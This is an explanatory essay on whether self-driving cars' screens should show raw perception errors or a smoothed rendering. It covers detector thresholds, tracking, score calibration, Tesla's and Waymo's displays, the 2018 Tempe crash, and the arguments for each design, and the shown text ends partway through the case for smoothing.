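# Should a car's screen show its perception errors or a smoothed picture of the road?

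## What the car's screen shows and what is in dispute

Many cars that can steer and brake by themselves have a screen with a live drawing of the road, showing lanes, other vehicles and pedestrians. The drawing comes from perception software, which turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (laser range-finding) into a list of objects and their positions. This software makes mistakes, and the screen's designers have to decide how many of them to show. An unfiltered display shows them all, because it draws detections as the software produces them. For a smoothed rendering, the system tracks and cleans up the detections, then redraws the scene, usually with ready-made 3D models of cars and people. People disagree about which display better informs the person in the car, and the answer probably depends on what that person has to do.

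Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at dusk. A van is parked at the kerb, a woman in a dark coat is waiting beside it, a cyclist is riding ahead, and there is a recycling bin on the pavement. On an unfiltered display, the label on the van's box switches from "truck" to "bus" and back, the cyclist's box vanishes for half a second, and the bin is marked "person". The woman has no box at all. A smoothed rendering shows a stationary grey van, a cyclist moving at an even pace, crisp lane lines and a correctly drawn bin. The woman is missing here too, because the software has no detection of her to redraw. Someone who glances at the flickering boxes gets at least a hint that detection is poor in this light, while the smoothed rendering shows a tidy street with nobody waiting to cross.

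The woman is a miss, a real object the software does not detect. The "person" on the pavement is a false detection, an object the software reports where there is none. The van and the cyclist are unstable detections, which appear and disappear or change label from one moment to the next.

How an error looks on the screen is a poor guide to how much it matters. A harmless error does not change how the car drives. The van's wrong label is harmless because the car would leave the same space around a parked truck as around a parked bus. A consequential error makes the car drive wrongly or fail to react. Failing to detect the woman could be either kind. If she stays on the kerb, the car passes just as it would have anyway, but if she steps out, it does not brake. Even the error with the bin could matter if the car stops suddenly for it with another car close behind. The driver cannot tell which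 kind of error it is from a box or a missing box, and much of the argument over unfiltered displays is about this problem.

### Supervising drivers and passengers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale of driving automation that most of the industry uses, with levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road constantly and correct the system when it makes a mistake. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must take over when the system prompts them to. At Level 4 the system needs no human backup within its permitted area and conditions, and it brings the car to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 has no limits on area or conditions.

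At Level 2, the driver supervises the automation. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual page for the company's most capable driver-assistance package, requires drivers to be fully attentive and ready to take over at all times. It also makes them responsible for learning the system's limitations and warns them never to predict whether the car will stop at an intersection. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019), a doctoral thesis on telling drivers how uncertain the automation is, concludes that drivers cannot be expected to memorise a system's limits, partly because the developers may not know all of them. If Kunze is right, drivers need help while driving, where the software is weak and early enough to act. A screen could in principle give them that help in a way a manual cannot.

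Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* that passengers, here meaning people in a Level 4 or 5 car, can read, work or even sleep. Passengers also have very little means of correcting the car. WardsAuto counted four buttons for the rider in a Level 4 minivan run by the robotaxi company Waymo, which were for starting the ride, pulling over early, working the door locks and calling for help. A passenger can do nothing about a flickering box around a cyclist, but may well want to know why the car has stopped, or whether it has detected the man on the crossing. A Level 3 user is between a driver and a passenger, free to ignore the road until the car asks them to take over and then, as Kunze describes it, likely to be taken by surprise.

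Both kinds of user have to decide how far to trust the car. Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches its reliability, and overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability. Kunze compares this to riding as a passenger. Most people stop watching the road when an old friend who drives well is at the wheel, but beside a visibly nervous young stranger they watch every move and may ask to take over. Both reactions suit the driver, whereas dozing off beside the stranger would be overtrust. An automated system is harder to judge because it can drive like the friend on one street and like the stranger on the next.

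Suppose the software detects waiting pedestrians at 99 of 100 crossings by day but only 90 of 100 at dusk. A driver who has used the car only in daylight and expects one miss in 100 has well-calibrated trust by day, but at dusk will underestimate the miss rate by a factor of ten. Even by day, one miss in 100 crossings is far too many for a supervising driver to look away. Trust can also be too low, and a display that scared people away from a reliable car would leave their trust poorly calibrated too. Jansen and colleagues worry as much about people who never use reliable automated cars because they distrust them as about people who monitor them too little.

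### What production cars draw today

Tesla's package requires a supervising driver, and the encyclopedia article *Tesla Autopilot* classes it as Level 2. El Balad's *ما وجه الشبه بين قيادة سيارة تسلا الذاتية الجديدة ولعبة GTA؟* (2026), an Egyptian news report, describes the picture on its screen until late 2026 as simplified geometric shapes on a dark background. According to the manual from that period, the picture includes the roadway and "detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, curbs, bicyclists, and more", and it highlights the objects that the system is actively controlling for. The manual adds that the picture may not be a "holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and that the car uses camera data that the picture may leave out. Tesla does not disclose there whether the objects come straight from the detector or are cleaned up first.

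Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, an enthusiasts' guide to an older version of the software, records that the cars reacted to speed bumps for several releases before the screen drew them, so a blank stretch of road on the display did not mean that the software had missed a bump. The same guide notes that the screen's orange traffic cones stand for cones, construction barrels "or sometimes mailboxes". The detector may have misclassified the mailbox as a cone, or it may have had no category for mailboxes and used the nearest available shape. An owner trying to learn the software's limits from the display could not tell which.

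On 21 November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to a group of early-access owners, with wide release planned for December. Its new display, Reality View, is a generated video of the car seen from above and behind, as if from a drone. *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it shows surrounding vehicles and pedestrians in real time, with realistic buildings, trees and street signs. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) mentions a floating arrow that points to the roundabout exit the car is about to take. Tesla's release notes, as reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out "GTA-Style" Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), describe the change as "replacing explicit model signals with a single end-to-end visualization".

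That phrase suggests that the old picture drew on separate outputs of the software, such as cars and lane lines, and that the new one does not. According to Elon Musk's posts, collected in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the video comes from a small version of Tesla's "world model", a network that generates realistic driving scenes. It works from the recent output of the company's vision encoder, the network that turns camera images into a form other networks can use. The driving software uses the same encoder, so the picture and the driving have a common source, but Tesla has not said that they share a list of objects.

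Reality View is hard to classify because it looks even smoother than a smoothed rendering but isn't assembled from cleaned-up detections and stock 3D models. It also has visible errors. Anderson saw kerbs and lane markings that appeared to morph and shift, and Teslarati, a Tesla-friendly outlet, found that the illusion broke down near road signs. But a kerb that wobbles in a generated video may reflect a fault in the video rather than in anything that steers the car. It also seems possible for the video to show a convincing pedestrian when the driving network isn't responding to one. Tesla's release notes give no figure for how often the video and the driving network agree, so drivers have no sound basis for drawing conclusions from wobbles or taking comfort from their absence.

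The picture also lags by around one second, according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time. Musk has said that Tesla can cut the delay by roughly 35%, which would still leave the picture some 9 metres behind. The delay hardly matters for checking the planned route, but it is a serious handicap for catching something the car has missed before it reaches the crossing, and the driver would do better to look through the windscreen. TechRadar interprets the feature's main aim as giving owners confidence that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (DaSilva, 2026) is more critical, making its complaint in the headline and classing the feature as a party trick.

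Waymo's screen is for passengers. In a letter to California's regulator, the company reports more than 450,000 paid "rider only" trips a week across four states. Its detailed public explanations of the screen date from 2017 to 2019, and the screen may have changed since, but they are still useful because they give reasons for the design.

Waymo (2019) said that riders always have "a simplified view of the activity our sensors are picking up", along with text such as "yielding to pedestrians" when the car waits. The company wanted to inform people without overwhelming them. Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo was still adjusting how prominently the screen showed different objects. Pedestrians and cyclists stood out, buildings were fainter, and less relevant things such as trees appeared only about every five seconds.

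In an interview in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user-experience research and design, describes a screen that at the time mixed raw sensor data with redrawn shapes. It drew pedestrians and cyclists from the actual lidar points, because riders liked seeing arms and legs move in real time. An earlier version drew other cars the same way, but laser light reflects only from surfaces that face the sensor, so the cars looked half-finished, "almost like an error". The designers feared that riders would doubt how well the technology understood its surroundings, so they replaced the cars' points with flat blue rectangles.

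The half-drawn cars were raw data that accurately showed where the laser light had landed, so a rider who read them as perception errors would have been misled. For that reason, this is not quite a case of a company hiding something awkward to protect trust, though critics of polished displays could cite it as one. WardsAuto describes the rider screen occasionally lighting up "like x-ray screen" to reveal the lidar mapping underneath, and credits the simple interface with building trust instantly. Raw sensor data may have impressed riders there, whereas a half-drawn car might have worried them.

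Waymo's openness about this choice is unusual. Jansen and colleagues think manufacturers are unlikely to communicate the weaknesses of their own software, and Tesla's manual, which has just two sentences on what the picture may leave out, is consistent with that view. This makes it hard to judge from manufacturers' descriptions how these displays affect users, so the evidence has to come mostly from experiments.

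Two questions are in dispute, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether visible misses, flicker and wrong labels teach a supervising driver where the automation fails, or whether so many of them are harmless that the driver tires of them and stops responding, as people do with alarms that rarely matter. The second is whether a clean or lifelike picture leads people to overestimate how well the car perceives the road.

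## How detections become a picture, and what smoothing removes

Whether drivers can learn from perception errors depends first on which errors reach the screen. Carmakers do not publish their display software, but production systems probably use something close to the standard sequence of steps in research on object detection and tracking. Each step discards information or adds information the camera did not supply, and several also add delay.

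### From camera image to drawn figure

The detector is a neural network that takes one camera image and returns a list of candidate objects. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) describes each candidate as having a class label such as "person", a confidence score, and a box with a centre, a width and a height. The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means stronger support from the network for that detection. At 10 frames a second, a detector that finishes each image before the next one arrives adds at most 0.1 seconds of delay. If the detector returns no candidate for an object, no later step can recover the object from that image.

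The software then discards every candidate that scores below a set threshold, such as 0.5, because the raw list is long and mostly wrong. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), an unfinished study of detection in bad weather, started from candidates with scores as low as 0.001. Applying the threshold takes almost no time and removes most false detections, but it also removes real objects with low scores and leaves no mark where they were. Even an unfiltered display needs a threshold in practice, so it also leaves out most of what the detector returned.

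A detector often puts several overlapping boxes around one object, so the next step removes duplicates. The usual method keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This method can also delete the box of a different person standing close by. Suppose two people's boxes are equally tall and 50 cm wide, and one is 15 cm to the side of the other. The boxes share a strip 35 cm wide and together cover 65 cm, so their overlap is 0.54. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes one person's box. This step adds no noticeable delay, and on the screen its mistakes look like any other missed detection.

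So far the software has treated each image separately. A tracker links detections across images, so that boxes in successive frames count as the same person. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. SORT, an older tracker that *ByteTrackV2* (2023) takes as its baseline, models motion with this filter alone. After matching, some boxes have no track and some tracks have no box. *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) gives the examples of an object entering the scene, which produces an unmatched box, and an object disappearing from it, which leaves an unmatched track.

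The tracker needs one rule for starting a track and another for stopping it. A start rule might require detections in two consecutive frames before an object appears on the screen. This removes false detections that last a single frame, but it delays every real object by one frame. A stop rule might keep a track until the third consecutive miss, and the screen would draw the object at its predicted position in the meantime. This hides misses of one or two frames, but it also keeps an object on the screen for a little while after it has gone.

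Boxes also jitter from frame to frame, even around a parked van. The filter reduces the jitter by moving the drawn position only part of the way towards each new measurement:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the predicted position is the last estimated position. If K is 0.3 and the measurement errors are independent from one frame to the next, the jitter shrinks to about 42% of its original size. But the figure trails a moving person by (1 − K)/K frames, which is 2.3 frames here, or about 33 cm at a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second. A filter that also estimates speed removes the lag for someone walking steadily, but the lag returns briefly when someone standing at the kerb steps out, which is when it matters most.

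In the last step, the software chooses a 3D model to match each object's label. The label may come from a vote over recent frames, so a van whose label flips between "truck" and "bus" is drawn steadily as a truck. The 3D model also adds detail that the detector did not measure. In 2022 Tesla gave the saloon car on its screens wheels, windows and a glass roof, according to Rodriguez Morrison's *Tesla may release more detailed vehicle visualizations soon*, but a box labelled "car" contains no information about a roof. Similarly, a bin that the detector consistently labels "person" is drawn with arms and legs, and a detection that barely passed the threshold looks as definite as one that scored 0.99.

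This smoothing removes errors that change over time: flicker, jitter, brief false detections and label changes. It doesn't remove misses, false detections or wrong labels that persist.

Researchers have built displays that show perception output without smoothing it. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, ran a network that assigns every pixel to a class on video of a real drive and coloured the road users accordingly, so that viewers could notice wrong labels and rapid changes. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, used similar overlays, which could label a cyclist as a pedestrian or draw a badly fitting outline, and viewers had mixed reactions to the inconsistency. Colley and colleagues assume that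 people may take an undrawn object for an undetected one. That reading would be natural but often wrong, because the object may have scored just under the threshold, may have had its box discarded in favour of a neighbour's, or may belong to a class that the designers chose not to draw, as in one of Colley and colleagues' own designs, which showed moving road users but not signposts.

### Two pedestrians in ten frames

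In the same dusk crossing, a man now walks across the road while the woman in the dark coat waits beside the van. The camera runs at 10 frames a second. Over one second, the detector's score for the man varies as follows, with dots marking the frames in which the screen draws him.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
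| Threshold 0.5, no tracking | ● | ● | – | – | ● | ● | ● | – | ● | ● |
| Threshold 0.5, with tracking | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Threshold 0.3, no tracking | ● | ● | ● | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

With a threshold of 0.5 and no tracking, the man appears in 7 of the 10 frames. His figure disappears at frame 3, returns at frame 5, disappears again at frame 8 and returns at frame 9. The tracked version starts a track on the second consecutive hit and ends it on the third consecutive miss. It draws him continuously from frame 2 to frame 10, because his longest run of misses, in frames 3 and 4, is one short of the limit. In frames 3, 4 and 8, his drawn position comes only from prediction.

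The tracked picture first shows the man one frame late. During that 0.1-second delay, a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres. If he disappears behind the van after frame 10, the picture still shows him walking in frames 11 and 12.

Small changes to the rules alter the picture a good deal. If a track needs three consecutive hits to start, the man does not appear until frame 7, half a second later, when the car is 7 metres closer to him. If a track ends on the second consecutive miss, he disappears at frame 4 and returns at frame 6. Drivers do not know which rules their car uses, so they cannot tell whether a figure stays on the screen because the car is detecting it consistently or because the stop rule allows many misses.

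The woman's score stays between 0.30 and 0.45 for the whole second, and she appears in neither picture. Tracking cannot help because she never has a hit that could start a track. Taylor and colleagues observe that a miss leaves no trace at run time, which is true of both the flickering picture and the steady one. All the flicker in this scene comes from the man, whom the software detects most of the time.

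Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the woman appear in every frame and the man in all but frame 4. With tracking as well, both are on the screen from frame 2 onwards. But the lower threshold also lets through everything else that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. If the recycling bin scores 0.40 for "person" in every frame, it appears at the same time as the woman, and the start rule cannot separate them because both have an unbroken run of hits.

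Taylor and colleagues measured how many false boxes a detector can produce when its threshold is set to limit missed objects. They used YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector, without retraining it for driving, and defined the miss rate as the share of real objects in an image with no matching detection above the threshold. With a threshold chosen on clear days to keep the miss rate at 20%, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Choosing thresholds separately for night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. In a separate collection of fog, rain, snow and sand images, it met the same 20% target with only 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

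No driver could use a screen with 43 false boxes on it. A production system trained on night driving, with several cameras and a memory of earlier frames, should do much better than this detector, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size in a real car. Some objects will not appear at any threshold, because the detector never returns a candidate for them.

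*ByteTrack* (2021) uses weak detections to extend tracks but not to start them. It first matches high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then uses low-scoring boxes to continue the tracks that are still unmatched. Its successor, *ByteTrackV2*, varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 and found this method less sensitive to the setting than SORT. The man's weak boxes in frames 3 and 8 would supply measured positions in place of predicted ones. The woman would still be absent, but if she had scored above 0.5 for two frames as the car approached, her later weak scores would have kept her on the screen. The same would happen to the bin if it scored above 0.5 for two frames by chance.

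### What a confidence score is worth

A threshold of 0.5 sounds as if it meant "more likely than not". It has that meaning only if the detector is well calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the plain definition, which is that predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. The formal version in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* is stricter, because it has to hold for every label y and every box r as well as every score p:

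Pr(detection is correct | p, y, r) = p

A score of 0.6 should then mean 60% for a distant cyclist and for a nearby car alike.

A detector's confidence score often doesn't match the chance that the detection is correct. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) reports that the size of this error depends on the size of the box, so a score of 0.6 can mean a different chance of being correct for a distant child than for a nearby adult. Processing after the network can also shift the scores. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that it made one widely used detector underconfident about objects and overconfident about background.

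Scores may also be unreliable in new conditions, because training fits them to the images in the training set. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that a detector may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and that the pattern can differ by class, size and region of the image. Suppose that 60 of every 100 "person" boxes scoring around 0.6 are people by day, but only 40 at dusk. The threshold lets through the same scores at both times, and the figures on the screen look equally solid.

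With calibrated scores, a designer can derive a threshold from the number of false alarms, λ, that someone would accept to avoid one miss, as Taylor and colleagues do. If a box has probability p of being a real object, dropping it has an expected loss of λ × p and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so keeping it is better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, meaning a false person is as bad as a missed one. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to accepting about 2.3 false alarms per miss avoided, and someone willing to accept nine would set it at 0.1.

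The sensible λ may differ between the screen and the brakes. A false figure on the screen draws a glance from the driver, while braking for a person who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. A designer therefore has good reason to give the display and the driving software different thresholds, but then they no longer use the same set of objects.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups detections by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share that are correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose one group has 80 detections with an average score of 0.9, and 72 are correct, so the gap is zero. A second group has 20 detections with an average score of 0.6, and 8 are correct, so the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is then 0.04.

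Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three models from the fast YOLO family stayed below 0.03 in every condition. Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The DETR result is somewhat suspect because its accuracy on clear images was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for the best YOLO model, which suggests that the shared training recipe did not suit it.

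The YOLO results look reassuring, but the same experiment shows that they are a poor guide to misses. For YOLO11m, one of the three, the calibration error fell slightly from clear weather to night, from 0.021 to 0.014, while the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55% to 36%. The measure covers only the boxes a detector returns, and a person it misses has no box and no score. The average error can also be low when most of a detector's boxes are weak but well calibrated, even if the few strong ones that reach a screen are not.

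*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) argues that calibration work concentrates on predicted objects and ignores missed ones, and that detectors learn to treat everything outside the annotated boxes as background. It describes the lack of a way to assess whether a planned path is free of obstacles as a major safety and research gap. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises a critique by Kuzucu and co-workers that also lists the neglect of missed objects among the faults of the standard measures.

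The confidence scores on existing boxes are fairly easy to correct. Isotonic regression does this after training by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed hit rates. In Kuzucu and co-workers' revised evaluation, its calibration error on COCO, a standard image collection, was more than 7 points lower than that of a method that builds calibration into training. Taylor and colleagues report from the same work that isotonic regression cut the error on foggy street scenes from 18.5 to 10.0, although the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Recalibration changes the scores on boxes but cannot add a box. Similarly, a display of confidence can show doubt only about things the software has at least provisionally detected.

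### Whether the picture reflects what steers the car

In a modular system, a perception program lists the objects around the car, a prediction program estimates where each one is going, and a planning program chooses a path. A screen that draws the planner's list gives a fair picture of what the car is responding to. But the display program may have its own threshold and tracking rules, so the woman could be missing from the screen while the planner, with a lower threshold, leaves room for her. The screen could also show a steady figure for an object that the planner keeps losing.

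A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much damage such losses can do. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and labelled her a vehicle. Lidar then labelled her "other", meaning an unknown object, at 5.2 seconds and a vehicle at 4.2 seconds. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the label alternated several times between the two. It became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

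Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the record of where the pedestrian had been. It then either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects with the new label normally do, which for a vehicle or a bicycle meant continuing along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predicted paths crossed the car's path. She was walking across the road the whole time, and a continuous record of her positions would probably have shown this.

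The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to guard against false alarms. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits they had set, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). So the trade-off between misses and false alarms, which sets the screen's threshold, also shaped how the car braked.

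On an unfiltered display, the label changes in Tempe would look like the harmless ones on the parked van. They differed in how the rest of the software responded, which no display of detections shows.

The case also shows that smoothing can address a fault directly as well as hide one. Uber later changed the driving software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, which is also a form of smoothing. Smoothing only the display would have produced one steady figure and left the fault in place. A viewer could not tell from the picture which kind of smoothing the system used.

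A better display probably would not have saved the woman. The operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, but the operator's job was to watch the road, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds while a television show streamed on her phone. Even an attentive operator with an unfiltered display would have had only a few seconds to interpret its changing labels.

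In networks trained end to end, steering depends less directly on the object list. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's approach at a research workshop in October 2025. According to the transcript, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), one large network takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces the car's next action, and it no longer does "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. The same network can still output objects, traffic lights, road edges and a 3D map of occupied space, which help with training and debugging. Elluswamy called every output except the control actions auxiliary.

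He gave his reasons at more length in a second talk, published as *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026). He said many competitors keep perception, prediction and planning separate, and that the connections between these modules lose details such as how uncertain a measurement was. His example was a Tesla waiting for some chickens to cross the road. He argued that a modular system would need something like a chicken-leg detector to work out whether the birds meant to cross. If he is right, a picture made from an object list loses detail in the same way. If the screen's library of images had no chicken, the car would appear to be waiting at an empty road.

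If the drawn objects are side outputs of such a network, the picture can be wrong when the driving is right, and vice versa. The two kinds of error are probably related, though, because the side outputs and the steering come from the same network. A person who barely registers in the shared layers will probably affect neither the picture nor the steering. Neither talk gives a figure for how often the picture and the driving agree, and both talks were showcases for Tesla's technology.

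Elluswamy also said that Tesla can attach side outputs during training and detach them when the car is driving, using them only for debugging. A display must therefore rely on whichever outputs Tesla keeps running. He did not say which those are or what feeds the screen.

Generated video can also leave out objects. In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed a recorded drive recreated for testing by a world model, the kind of network behind Reality View. The recreated scene reproduced a pedestrian and a dog accurately but left out a stop sign, which he said was not the important detail. That may be true for the test, but a driver could not use such a picture to check whether the software had registered the stop sign. The network he showed was a test simulator, and nothing published establishes whether Reality View omits objects in the same way.

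Other developers have disclosed little more. NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026), a marketing page, says that its open driving models produce visible traces of their reasoning alongside the planned path. These traces are for engineers and regulators, and the page does not claim that the reasoning determines the path. Buyers of these systems generally do not know which network output the screen draws, what threshold and tracking rules apply to it, or how often the car responds to an object on the screen.

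## The case for showing errors and the case for smoothing them

Carmakers have to decide how many of the software's errors to show on the screen. The arguments for and against showing them come from researchers and designers who had different users in mind. Kunze wrote about people in Level 3 cars whose attention is on something else. Colley and colleagues, a group at Ulm University in Germany that favours visible errors, have studied passengers. The choice probably matters most to a driver who is supervising the car, so parts of both arguments have to be extended further than the researchers and designers took them.

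### The argument for an unfiltered display

The case for showing errors is that a supervising driver should see detections as the software produces them, with their gaps, flicker and wrong labels. It rests on four premises.

1. Drivers cannot learn the automation's limits in advance.

Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, give a reason to think that no list of limits could be complete. Incomplete inputs and simplified algorithms make an automated system uncertain, and it may then behave erratically. Such conditions can come and go within one drive. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera while the road runs west, and no manual could list every such stretch. In his thesis, Kunze therefore asks for a design that lets even the most novice driver judge, accurately and without effort, how likely a situation is to exceed what the system can safely handle.

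Supporters of smoothing can accept all of this, because it shows that drivers need help on the road but not that the screen should show them raw errors. Kunze himself tested displays that summed up the system's uncertainty, first with a human-like symbol in the instrument cluster and later with a cue that people could take in without looking straight at it.

2. Trust should match the automation's abilities, and designers can bring it closer by revealing how the automation works.

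Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on why people rely on automation too much or too little. Their first advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They worry that people base trust partly on things unrelated to the automation's ability. In one study they cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. They also want trust to vary with the situation, so they recommend showing how past performance depends on circumstances.

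Lee and See's most important recommendation here is to reveal the automation's "intermediate results in a way that is comprehensible to the operators". A detected pedestrian is an intermediate result, because the software produces it between receiving the camera image and issuing the steering command. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, consider this recommendation the most relevant to automated driving. They leave out the words about comprehensibility when they quote it, but add that the aim is to make the automation understandable.

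A defender of smoothing would say that flickering boxes may be hard to understand. Lee and See note that the amount of information has to suit the time available for a decision, which for a supervising driver may be a second or two. Their advice to show intermediate results is no reason to prefer raw boxes to tracked ones, because the tracker's output and the planner's list of objects are intermediate results too. A plain message that the car misses more pedestrians after dark would follow their advice to show past performance, without any flicker.

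3. An unfiltered picture lets a driver see where the software is failing, and sometimes why.

In their 2021 study of coloured overlays, Colley and colleagues argue that viewers can tell from wrong labels and rapid changes when the car is uncertain about an object. They say the purpose is to calibrate trust "instead of trying to increase it". They object to abstract symbols of uncertainty, such as a face or a set of bars, because these don't show the viewer what the car is uncertain about. A driver who sees the cyclist's box vanish knows that the car is having trouble with the cyclist, but a reading of 60% sure could refer to the cyclist or the lane line.

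Flicker can also warn a driver of future errors. Suppose that on one drive in ten the front camera has a smear that the driver cannot see. With a clean lens, a pedestrian's box flickers at 10 of 100 crossings, and the software misses a waiting pedestrian at 1 of 100. With a smeared lens, the box flickers at 50 and the software misses a pedestrian at 10. Before the first crossing, the chance of a miss is about 1.9%. A flickering box raises the probability of a smeared lens from 10% to about 36%, and the chance of a miss at the next crossing to about 4.2%. After a steady box, the chance of a miss is about 1.5%. Drivers won't calculate this, but one who sees the flicker and watches the kerb more closely is responding correctly. The inference works only if flicker and misses share a cause, which is plausible for a dirty lens and less so for a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

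Software could reach the same conclusion, though, and probably more reliably than someone glancing at a screen. It could count how often its detections drop out and turn on a warning light. The screen is also less likely to show why the software fails than where, because a box flickers in much the same way whether the cause is glare, darkness or an unusual coat.

Missed detections are a bigger problem for this premise. Colley and colleagues say their overlay encodes uncertainty directly because it colours only detected objects. But this shows only whether an object passed the detection threshold, so a pedestrian who scores just below it gets no colour, just like empty pavement.

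4. Designers who smooth the picture withhold evidence from the person who must act on it.

At Level 2, the carmaker makes the driver responsible for catching the software's mistakes and also decides whether the driver gets to see them. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox*, question showing errors to passengers, but they think that remote operators who know about a system's imperfections could better recognise when to take control, and that the same information would help developers. Brandt et al. (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding*, suggest that a picture of a driverless car's detections may help the staff who assist it remotely understand its state, and that colouring individual pixels may be more transparent than drawing boxes.

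A supervising driver, however, can see the road through the windscreen, whereas a remote assistant works from screens. The driver must watch the road whatever the display shows, and at 50 km/h the car travels 28 metres during a two-second look at the display. Supporters of the unfiltered display can argue that nobody watches the road equally well for a whole hour, so a hint about when to concentrate may be worth a short glance. That argument depends on the glance being short, and a picture full of errors may take longer to read than a smoothed one.

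### The argument for a smoothed rendering

Supporters of smoothing argue from five premises that the screen should show the system's best estimate of the scene and leave out the raw errors.

1. Most perception errors are harmless.

Omeiza and colleagues give an example of software mistaking a van for a bus. They expected advanced automated cars to make few obvious driving errors, so the car in their simulator obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions even when half of its spoken remarks about the scene were wrong.

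But that experiment was built on the assumption that the errors were harmless, and Omeiza and colleagues don't count how many real perception errors affect driving. They also warn that in complicated traffic even small inaccuracies could lead to poorer decisions, because a bicycle and a motorcycle look alike but move differently. In the Tempe crash, when the software changed the pedestrian's label, it lost its record of where she had been. Harmless errors can also be useful to see. With the smeared lens, the flicker didn't affect how the car drove, but it pointed to misses that would.

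2. A driver cannot tell a harmless error from a consequential one at a glance.

On the screen, changing labels would have looked much the same for the parked van as for the Tempe pedestrian. A driver who took every change seriously would react to many that didn't matter, especially if serious errors are rare, while one who ignored them all would miss the few that did.

One reply is that drivers do not have to work out what each error means. They can treat flickering boxes as a sign of bad conditions and watch the road more closely.

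Designers might also try to show the driver only the errors that could change the car's path. When a label is in doubt, the planning program could work out a path for each possible label, and the screen could show the doubt only if the paths differed. The parked van's flickering label would then disappear from the screen. But the test relies on accurate predictions from the software. In Tempe, no predicted path crossed the car's until the last 1.5 seconds, so the test would have classed the early label changes as harmless. It also could not flag a person the software missed, because there would be no labels to compare.

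3. Flicker clutters the picture and draws the driver's eyes from the road.

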